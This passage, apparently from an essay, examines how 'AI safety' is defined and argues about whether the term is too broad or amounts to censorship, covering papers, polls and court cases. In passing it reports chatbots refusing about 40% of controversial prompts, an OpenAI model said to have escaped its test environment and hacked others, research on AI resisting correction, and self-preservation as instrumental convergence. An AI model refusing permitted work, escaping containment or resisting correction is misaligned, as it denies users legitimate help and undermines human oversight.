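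If a minister had asked in December 2024 whether AI had become safer since Bletchley, her officials could have told her that o1 solved four more hacking challenges than the best comparison model, that simple jailbreaks still worked on Claude, and that a language model had steered a poorer teenager away from diplomacy. But they could not have said how many solved challenges were too many, or how much fairer career advice would have to be to offset one more. A government could cite the most flattering figure, as companies do, and its opponents could cite another.

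A narrower definition of AI safety would not by itself have settled how much risk was acceptable. SB 1047 covered only catastrophes, which would have limited the harms courts had to consider, but they would still have had to decide when a risk of catastrophe was "unreasonable".

Some participants at Bletchley suggested firmer tests. Governments might presume certain models dangerous until proven safe, or limit how often a model may fail or surprise its users, though participants did not agree on a numerical limit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records these among the more ambitious ideas that participants left for later summits.

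## Whether the term should be broad or narrow

By early 2024 governments had promised to make AI safe without settling what that meant, and people in the field were openly arguing about the term "AI safety". Some wanted to reserve it for catastrophes, others wanted it to cover every kind of harm, and a few thought people should use it less. Experiments can't settle a dispute about definitions, but advocates of the narrow and broad definitions also make claims about how researchers work and what the public believes, and researchers have tested a few of those claims.

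### Different names for different problems

In March 2024 Yudkowsky told Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, that the projects of stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly should have different names. He thought it was usually wiser to think about different problems differently, so broadening a definition was usually foolish.

Preventing harm from AI products and preventing human extinction require different work. An auditor can compare thousands of a bank's past loans, but there are no past human extinctions to compare. Still, different problems can share a name. "Medicine" covers both skin rashes and heart surgery without confusing patients about which specialist to see. A shared name does damage when it hides which problem somebody means. A hospital that advertised "successful medicine" because its rash treatment worked would mislead heart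 patients, and an AI company can mislead people in much the same way with the word "safe".

Albergotti agreed with Yudkowsky and asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects people from physical harm at work, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. No agency could do all of that well. But this is an argument about how to divide the work, and a government can divide the work even if it calls all of it "AI safety". The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, oversees both lettuce and pacemakers and employs different specialists for each.

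In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, instead advised people to name their specific concern, so that someone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. Anyone who followed this advice would also say "extinction" when they meant extinction, and would hardly need the phrase "AI safety", although people often cite the advice as an argument for the narrow sense. ISO and IEC make a similar recommendation when they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The advice works well for a speech or a law but less well for an institution, because a government cannot name an institute after everything it tests.

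The political argument for narrowness came from an unnamed attendee at a panel of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. The attendee worried that a broad definition lumps the inherently political work of content moderation together with nonpolitical work such as protection against biological weapons, and that "AI safety" might then come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". The fear was understandable, since the panel met less than two weeks after Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

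Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti some reason to doubt this warning. She pointed out that both parties had some interest in teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and worker surveillance. A definition that covered these and biological weapons would be broad without being especially partisan. The warning applies mainly to a few subjects, such as hate speech and diversity, and a definition could leave those out to avoid a partisan fight and still include many other present harms.

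### Lazar and Nelson's case for breadth

Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued for a broad meaning in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in the journal *Science*. They called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies software together with the people and institutions around it. They also noted that large companies were apparently investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust-and-safety teams that dealt with existing products. In their view, people use unchecked digital technology to gain money and influence, which harms democracy, human rights and social justice, so making AI safe means reducing those risks too.

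The argument for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety is separate from the argument for a broad definition of the term. The first is convincing, because a medical model's danger depends partly on how nurses use it when they are tired. But it applies to catastrophes as well. Whether a chatbot's advice leads to a biological attack depends on who can buy the equipment and whether anybody checks the orders. A researcher could therefore accept a sociotechnical approach and still work only on catastrophes.

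The argument about values is more difficult. Engineers can often agree that a broken hand is a harm even if they disagree about how much risk to accept. People who disagree about social justice may not agree on what counts as a harm, so they could call the same system safe or unsafe depending on their politics. However, any danger AI poses to democracy remains even if the definition leaves democracy out.

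Nelson also told Albergotti that academic researchers, and then trust-and-safety teams, had first worked out what safe algorithms required, and that they had always defined safety broadly. She said Britain's AI Safety Institute had narrowed the meaning and the United States was keeping the original one.

She has a point about the work, since people were studying unsafe algorithms long before ChatGPT, but her claim is doubtful as a history of the phrase. Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade the only people who used it were a small group worried about catastrophe, which fits Krueger's recollection. It also doesn't matter very much who came first, because a word's original use doesn't settle how it should be used now. "Computer", for example, once meant a person who did sums.

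### Which concept would be best to have?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini set the history aside and ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering, because it treats a concept as a tool that people can improve. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto.

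Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin with a gap between what researchers say and what they do. Many would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but they then treat bias and privacy as marginal to the field. The two philosophers compare three possible definitions:

| | A research project belongs if it | Examples of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI | Research on who may legitimately hold power, or on new benefits of AI |
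| Catastrophic Conception | Aims mainly to prevent catastrophes from future AI | Research on bias, privacy and most other present harms |
| Engineering Conception | Applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Philosophical work on whether AI would seek power; proposals to license large models |

They judge each definition by how well it serves two purposes. The first is to explain why the field's central projects belong together. Most technical safety researchers experiment on existing models, and their methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text that contained them. A definition limited to future catastrophes would therefore separate work on problems that share a cause and often a remedy.

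The second purpose is to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a definition can affect harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get money and which experts politicians consult. They imagine three research communities, each organised around a different definition. The first supports whatever work is likely to reduce harm most. The other two rule out some useful projects from the start. In the community focused on catastrophic risk, for example, two teams might run the same experiment on a present-day model, but only the team that connected it to future systems would count as doing safety research.

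An obvious objection is that work on catastrophes would lose out in the first community. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it were expected to reduce harm more than other work, it would still come first, though they suspect it wouldn't.

This reply assumes that somebody can compare the projects, but the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe depends largely on a guess about its probability, as the arithmetic of extinction showed. A cautious committee might always choose to prevent unfair loan refusals because it could show results within a year, while one that liked large numbers might always pick pandemic prevention.

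The comparison of the three communities is also rather unfair to the narrow definitions, because a community that always chooses the best project from a complete list cannot do worse than one that chooses from a shorter list. Real funders make mistakes, and a separate budget can protect important work when they do. A city, for example, keeps paying its fire brigade after a year without fires. This is a reason to keep separate budgets for work on catastrophes and on fairness, whatever the field is called.

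Harding and Kirk-Giannini want much more integration, with researchers on both kinds of harm publishing in the same places and AI companies no longer keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Google took a step in this direction when it merged its ethics reviewers with its moderators, but the merger also shows the risk that one team's habits will replace the other's.

Even their broad definition would be too narrow for some advocates of a broad term. It mostly excludes questions about power and legitimacy, which matter greatly to people who worry about democracy. It also excludes some remedies for people AI has already harmed. For example, a bank that explains to a rejected borrower how to challenge its decision gives her some justice, but the explanation may not prevent the next bad decision. Some ethics researchers reject the word "safety" altogether, partly because they think it draws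 attention away from such problems.

It is also unclear how much the term should cover. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, raises the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Exhaust fumes damage people's health, but a buyer who looks up a car's safety rating expects to read about crashes. Under the Safety Conception, pollution from a data centre's power supply would be an AI safety problem because it, too, harms people's health. That may be sensible, but it is very different from what most people at Bletchley had in mind.

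### What safety researchers study

Counting published papers can show whether the narrow sense describes the field as it is. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry that equating safety with existential risk could put off researchers with other motives and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist useful safety measures. They set out to find which risks peer-reviewed research had addressed.

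A search of two large databases of academic papers, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Another search, which started from 11 influential papers, added 117. Excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one very specific use left 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or a blurred picture that a model misreads. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included research on explaining a model's decisions. The third dealt with systems whose designers had misunderstood the requirements. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system modifying itself or resisting correction, and included papers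 that directly discussed existential risk.

Silva found a similar result in a different set of papers. Of 2,182 safety papers from leading AI conferences, only 28 (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk.

These figures are strong evidence that most published safety research is not explicitly about extinction, but they probably understate how many safety researchers worry about it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss extinction a great deal, and included few papers that had not been peer-reviewed. Their search for "robust" must also have found some people who don't think of their work as AI safety, although the check for a safety motive should have removed many of them. A paper's topic also does not always reveal its author's motive. A researcher who fears what a superintelligence would do if it cheated for rewards may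 study the same fault in a cleaning robot.

Another of Silva's results is awkward for the broad definition, because 37% of the safety papers had abstracts that described no harm. Abstracts tended to describe attacks, outputs and jailbreaks rather than the people who might suffer from them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aim of reducing harm, so on a strict reading about 800 of these papers might not belong in it.

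### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of safety has widened, but they do not recommend a definition. They use an idea that the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016, that concepts related to harm tend to spread vertically, to milder cases, and horizontally, to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The term spread vertically as people began to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally as they began to include office workers, shunning and online abuse.

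Safety, Fearnley and Habli argue, has done the same in AI:

| Direction | Where it started | What people now include |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical (milder harm) | Bodily injury and severe psychological damage, such as trauma | Anxiety, low mood, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot |
| Horizontal (new kinds of harm) | Damage to health, property or the environment | Systemic injustice, such as biased hiring; existential risk |

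The second row makes both camps look like newcomers. To an engineer, people who worry about superintelligence have stretched the word as much as people who worry about social justice. This is only partly convincing, because killing people is the most familiar harm on the engineers' list, even if killing everyone is a new degree of it. Fearnley and Habli are more convincing when they add that existential risk also covers humanity's loss of control over its future, which is not an injury in the ordinary sense.

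They attribute much of the term's gradual broadening to the technology. Engineers could list most of what might go wrong with older machines, which followed fixed rules and did one job, but they cannot do this for a chatbot.

Broadening the term has benefits. A company that looks at many kinds of harm together can discover how they interact, as Anthropic did when its hacking filter made Fable easier to attack. Fearnley and Habli also expect it to improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases more than sixty years ago, and most of them concern physical harm. If safety can mean many things, the writer of a safety case has to specify which harms the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. However, the writer needs to explain the word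 only because it has become unclear.

Defining the term broadly has drawbacks, including quarrels between factions and more work than one discipline can handle. A broad definition also lets companies more easily pass off general improvements as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word becomes "operationally meaningless". They do not decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but they ask people to be explicit about what they mean. Aguirre gives similar advice.

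Whether "creep" is the right description depends on the starting point. Haslam was interested in how a concept changes over time, whereas Fearnley and Habli compare the engineers' definition with recent statements about AI, which they acknowledge is partly a comparison between two fields. The people who first spoke of AI safety may never have used the engineers' definition. If so, they borrowed a word and gave it a new meaning, and its later spread to bias and loneliness is a separate change.

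### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Advocates of a broad definition hope that a common field would bring safety and ethics researchers together. The best measurements of how far apart the two groups are come from Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83% of collaborations stay within one group. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Only 609 of the remaining 6,442 papers (9.5%) used terms from both lists.

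Authors were more likely than individual papers to use terms from both lists. Of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, 51% had done so. That figure is on the high side, because a single stray ethics term was enough to put a safety researcher in the mixed group. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side. Perhaps they also counted a collaboration between two mixed authors as staying within a group.

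Another measurement follows chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of all possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. This gap is smaller than one might infer from the 83% figure.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between safety and ethics depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general.

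The study did not measure what people called their work, so it does not show whether a shared name helps. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both words in its name, but Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks, which suggests that a name alone has little effect. They propose joint tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Such tests would give researchers a practical reason to work together, whatever they call the field.

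### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the narrow sense often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Most were American, and 1,500 were British.

Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

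The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
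| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of these changes is negative, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, most of the changes should be negative. Participants in every group of the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make ordinary people stop worrying about bias or job losses.

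But a participant can rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. Ethics researchers complain mainly about those choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Experiments on newspaper readers have therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the argument that extinction talk distracts institutions.

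### What the public means by "unsafe"

There seems to be no published survey that asked a representative sample what the phrase "AI safety" means. The closest is Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), for which an American polling company interviewed 10,890 people between April and August 2025. It asked in what ways they thought AI was unsafe, and sorted 4,565 written answers by each person's main concern:

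| Main concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
| Malicious use | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Lost jobs and other social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8% |
| AI that acts on its own, as in the *Terminator* films | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
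| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental damage | 2% |
| Cheating and other effects on education | 1% |

Americans evidently use "unsafe" very broadly. No single concern dominates, and about a fifth of the answers are about lost jobs or lazy thinking, which do not fit well into any of the four kinds of safety work. Many respondents used "bias" to mean that programmers had slipped their political opinions into AI, whereas *Gender Shades* measured whether a product worked equally well for different groups. One person who complained about AI's environmental impact added that this was not really a safety concern.

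Civiqs also found that 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans did not trust AI to be safe. Well over a year after the warning about "woke AI", the public had not split along party lines over whether AI was dangerous. People could still have disagreed about what the government should do, or disliked self-described AI safety experts, since the poll did not ask about either.

Some weaker evidence concerns persuasion. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on messages played to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The most effective script began with present problems, including lost jobs, privacy and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe. This supports a broad approach, though the present problems listed did not include racial or gender bias.

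In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. For the second, Engagious replaced these with an account of an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible. But the consultants also changed other parts of the script, so they cannot be sure how much the incident contributed. Participants in the first round had supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

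Experts do not always know the field's vocabulary either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The 21% figure measures familiarity with one technical term, so it does not show that the experts misunderstood "AI safety".

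There is much less evidence that the name itself confuses the public. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that people might think AI safety is only about extinction, but they reviewed research papers and did not survey the public. The person at the advisory committee feared that voters would think the term was about diversity, but offered no data. The Gemini affair is a vivid anecdote, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made people less willing to support tests for biological weapons. The Civiqs results can't show whether the name confuses people, partly because they exclude answers that expressed confusion.

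A fairly cheap poll could test these claims. Pollsters could tell one group that the government plans to spend $100 million on "AI safety" and another that it plans to spend $100 million on "preventing AI catastrophes", then ask both groups what they think the money will buy and whether they support the spending. If the first group expected rules about offensive jokes, Yudkowsky and Aguirre would have better evidence for their claims than they have now.

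## How safety came to be called censorship

Some critics of AI safety care more about the power the term gives people over speech than about whether it is broad or narrow. They argue that if a company or an official can call an opinion unsafe, "safety" is a polite word for censorship. Most of their argument comes from an older dispute over social media, and they began to apply it to chatbots in 2023.

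### The Twitter Files and Zuckerberg's letter

In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to it under a rule against hacked material, and Facebook limited its spread. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* points out that the Justice Department later presented the laptop's contents in court as authentic.

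Elon Musk bought Twitter two years later. From December 2022 he let the journalist Matt Taibbi and several others publish the company's internal messages, which became known as the Twitter Files. They showed that FBI agents had regularly sent Twitter lists of accounts that seemed to break its rules. Twitter acted on some reports and rejected others. Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision. In 2023 Twitter's lawyers, by then working for Musk, told a court that the documents did not show officials coercing the company.

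Both Democrats and Republicans complained to Twitter. A former employee told Congress in February 2023 that Donald Trump's White House had asked the company to remove an insulting tweet about him by the model Chrissy Teigen.

The best-known admission came from Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta owns Facebook. In a letter of 26 August 2024 to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, he wrote that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months in 2021 to censor some posts about COVID-19, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly. But he also wrote that Facebook made its own decisions to remove posts, so both sides can cite the letter. He wrote it under some pressure from Jordan's committee, which had prepared to hold him in contempt of Congress a year earlier.

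### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had already sued the Biden administration. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from urging platforms to remove lawful posts, and an appeals court kept a narrower version of the order. The Supreme Court threw out that version by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

They did so because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Suppose Facebook deletes a nurse's post about vaccines and she asks a court to restrain the officials who had complained about such posts. She has to show that Facebook deleted her post because of the officials, that this will probably happen to her again, and that an order against the officials would prevent it. But Facebook had its own rule against vaccine misinformation and might have deleted the post anyway. Justice Amy Coney Barrett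 found that the plaintiffs had not shown a "concrete link" between their treatment and what officials did, according to Just Security's *Unpacking the Supreme Court’s Punt on Alleged Government ‘Coercion’ of Social Media*. The National Constitution Center quotes her as writing, "We begin—and end—with standing." The Court therefore did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

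Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Murthy* (2024), would have ruled that the White House coerced Facebook into censoring at least one plaintiff, according to SCOTUSblog. He cited a Facebook executive's explanation that the company had removed certain posts because of pressure from the administration.

The majority's approach does make broad pressure campaigns hard to challenge in court. National Review's *Supreme Court Turns a Blind Eye to Federal Authorities Pressuring Social-Media Companies* (2024) criticises it for letting the executive branch restrict speech through "diffuse pressure". Fifty officials who complain for a year about a whole subject may have more effect than one who sends a threatening letter about a single post, but a court will find it harder to trace any particular deletion to them. Dorf on Law's *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) adds that the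 long-term stakes favour neither party, since a Republican administration could put pressure on platforms too.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided a month before *Murthy*, the justices agreed unanimously on the underlying principle that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The gun-rights group had alleged that a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. After *Murthy*, Free Press, which campaigns on media policy, argued that officials should be able to give platforms factual information about matters such as foreign interference and encouragement of violence.

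*Murthy* went back to the lower court and ended in a settlement in March 2026. The agreement bars the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from coercing social media companies to remove content. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026) calls the ban permanent, but Particle News reports that it lasts ten years. Particle News also reports that the agreement protects only the individual plaintiffs and posts by Missouri and Louisiana officials in their official roles, and that the agencies may still contact platforms if they don't threaten them.

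Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general and is now a senator, announced that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech" (Office of Sen. Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026)), but the settlement reaches no such conclusion. The government admitted no wrongdoing, and Lawfare points out that the Justice Department had stopped defending the officials' conduct once Trump took office. When both sides of a lawsuit want the same result, their agreement is poor evidence of what happened. The same caution applies to the settlement two months later of a suit by the writer Alex Berenson, when the Justice Department (2026) said officials had encouraged censorship that "suppressed wide swaths of protected speech".

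### Musk, Andreessen and Lukianoff

Musk brought the argument to AI in an April 2023 interview on Fox News. He complained that OpenAI was teaching its chatbot to be politically correct, which he equated with teaching it to lie, and announced a "truth-seeking" rival. That July he publicly launched xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot.

Musk presented this as a way of making AI safer. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. Being interesting would not necessarily protect people, since biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. But Musk was still arguing for AI safety, with a different account of what makes AI dangerous, in which a model that learns to lie about small things may one day lie about large ones. In August 2024, on the same day as Zuckerberg's letter, he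 supported SB 1047, California's proposed law to prevent AI catastrophes.

By then Axios had reported that Musk was leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing limits on offensive speech. It quoted him saying in May 2024 that AI should not say untrue things "even if those things are politically incorrect". He probably meant "even if the truth is politically incorrect". Axios also noted that Musk had restricted some of his critics on X, formerly Twitter.

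Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, made a more detailed argument in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. He had closely watched what he called the "trust and safety" wars over social media. He argued that governments and activists had pressed platforms to suppress hate speech and misinformation, and that the same people were now making the same demands of AI under the name "AI alignment".

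He grants that no service can permit everything, because every country bans some content and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company builds a system to remove the worst material, officials and pressure groups will demand that it remove more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He thinks it matters more for AI than for social media because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He therefore tells readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

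Andreessen wrongly presents "alignment" as a term used by people who worry about social harms, although many of the researchers who use it worry about extinction. But he still treats the two concerns separately. He dismisses the people who fear extinction as a cult, which is a different charge from censorship. He also accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, and recommends enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, including against biological attacks.

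Fortune (2023) noted that he gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. The Gemini affair provided one eight months later. The slippery slope is also less certain than he claims, because platforms have sometimes loosened their rules, as Twitter did after Musk bought it.

That October, Andreessen dropped the distinctions in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed names for what he considered a campaign against technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprinted the passage, which includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He had now listed three of the four fields that companies call AI safety as enemies, and "risk management" comes close to including the engineers. By December 2024 he was warning of a world run by AI that was "woke, biased, censored, politically controlled",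 according to UnHerd (2024).

Greg Lukianoff, the president of the civil-liberties group FIRE, gave Congress a more lawyerly version of the argument on 6 February 2024. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024) describes his subject as the risk that AI and its regulation pose to free speech and the creation of knowledge. He feared that a panic over AI would let a few people decide which ideas and questions everyone else could explore, in the name of safety or alignment. Existing law already covers fraud and defamation, whether or not someone uses a computer to commit them. His argument was mainly about what governments might do, so it did not depend on proving that they had already done it.

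### The House report of December 2024

Lukianoff was testifying to the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which Republicans had set up to investigate abuses of federal power. One of its members, Thomas Massie, submitted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for the record. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, that linked the platform dispute to AI policy. It warns that governments can use AI to censor people and can censor AI itself.

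The evidence for the first threat came largely from an earlier report on National Science Foundation grants to universities and non-profit groups for developing software that finds misinformation. Representative Harriet Hageman, who sat on the subcommittee, writes in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026) that some teams received millions of dollars. The most embarrassing thing the investigators found was a pitch from a University of Michigan team, which offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

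This first threat has little to do with AI safety. A classifier that searches Facebook for false claims about vaccines is a moderation tool, and somebody could object to it without having a view on how safe it is. Funding a tool also doesn't show that a platform used it to remove anything.

The second threat is about AI safety. Hageman quotes the staff's charge that the Biden administration had pressured companies to promote equity, prevent discrimination by algorithms and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". The staff treated the last two aims as evidence of censorship, though they affect speech differently. Preventing algorithmic discrimination can mean making a bank's software treat equally reliable borrowers alike, which doesn't restrict any borrower's speech. Reducing "harmful and biased outputs" does affect speech if the output is a chatbot's answer about immigration.

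They added that AI companies had "raced to comply", even "allowing the government to inspect new AI models before they are released". In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the American AI safety institute access to new models before release. Official inspection before publication alarms lawyers who care about free speech, because censors worked this way for centuries. But the institute, unlike a censor, had no power to block a release, and it was looking for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

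In 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, made a better argument about the institute by comparing it to CISA, an agency that started with a narrow, popular mission and came to concern itself with speech, including true statements. Both houses of Congress had voted unanimously in 2018 to create CISA, which protects power grids, financial networks and other infrastructure from attack. It then began meeting with social media companies about misinformation and passing on complaints about posts, a practice called "switchboarding". CISA also adopted the term "malinformation" for factual information used out of context to mislead or harm.

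The committee wants Congress to put limits on the renamed institute before passing any new AI rules, so that it cannot curtail speech "in the name of addressing so-called harms". This is an argument about concept creep inside a government office, and it doesn't depend on the institute having censored anyone. CISA is a fair example of such creep. The committee blames the Biden administration in its report's subtitle, but some of the activity the report describes took place around the 2020 election, when Trump was president, which suggests that a change of president is not enough to prevent the problem.

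### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke to heads of government and technology executives at the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. According to the transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told them, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead.

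The third of his four main points was that AI must remain free of ideological bias and that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He also attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for policing "so-called misinformation". He argued that protecting children from online predators was quite different from preventing adults from reading opinions that the government disliked.

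R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. But a rule can be risk-averse without limiting speech, as when it requires companies to test models for weapons knowledge. Vance also mixed different complaints. He suspected large companies of asking for safety regulation to hold back smaller rivals. That worry is reasonable, but it is about competition, and it would apply equally to safety rules for other products, such as batteries.

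His distinctions were often better than his slogans. He accepted that the internet should be safe for children, and promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse and to keep hostile governments from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands. He then conceded that not every worry about safety would "go out the window", but added that "focus matters". He did not say which concerns would stay, but judging by the rest of the speech, they would include child protection and national security and exclude misinformation.

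### Three premises

The argument that AI safety has become government censorship rests on three claims:

1. Officials pressed platforms to suppress lawful speech.
2. AI companies' safety rules limit what models will say on contested questions.
3. The government's AI safety policy demanded those limits.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Someone can accept the first two and still doubt the conclusion, because a company can adopt restrictive rules without any official asking it to.

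The first claim is largely true. Zuckerberg's letter and the messages Alito cites show that officials pressed hard over posts that people had a legal right to publish. It is uncertain how often the pressure changed the outcome. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who reported election posts to platforms in 2020, has been treated by Republican investigators as a partner of CISA. The group found that the companies acted on 35% of the links it sent them, usually by adding a label, so they evidently felt able to ignore most of its reports.

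But a response rate doesn't measure influence. Suppose officials report 1,000 posts and a platform acts on 350, of which it would have removed 300 anyway after complaints from ordinary users. The officials changed the outcome for 50 posts. Blaming the government for all 350 exaggerates its influence sevenfold, but blaming it for none because the platform has its own policy ignores the people who wrote those 50. Nobody has the figures to do this calculation properly for 2021, which was much of the plaintiffs' difficulty in *Murthy*.

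### What models refuse and which way they lean

There is good evidence for the second claim too. In early 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested leading chatbots with 140 prompts on controversial subjects. The chatbots refused about 40% of them. All refused to write posts opposing the participation of transgender women in women's tournaments, although most would write posts in favour. This difference is hard to justify as safety in the engineering sense of preventing injury.

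Refusals are easy to count, but a model can answer every question and still favour one political side. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 24 chat models 11 political questionnaires for a study published in 2024. Most of the models scored left of centre on most of them. Such tests force a model to pick an option, which users rarely do. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed the same year that models often answered differently when they could write freely.

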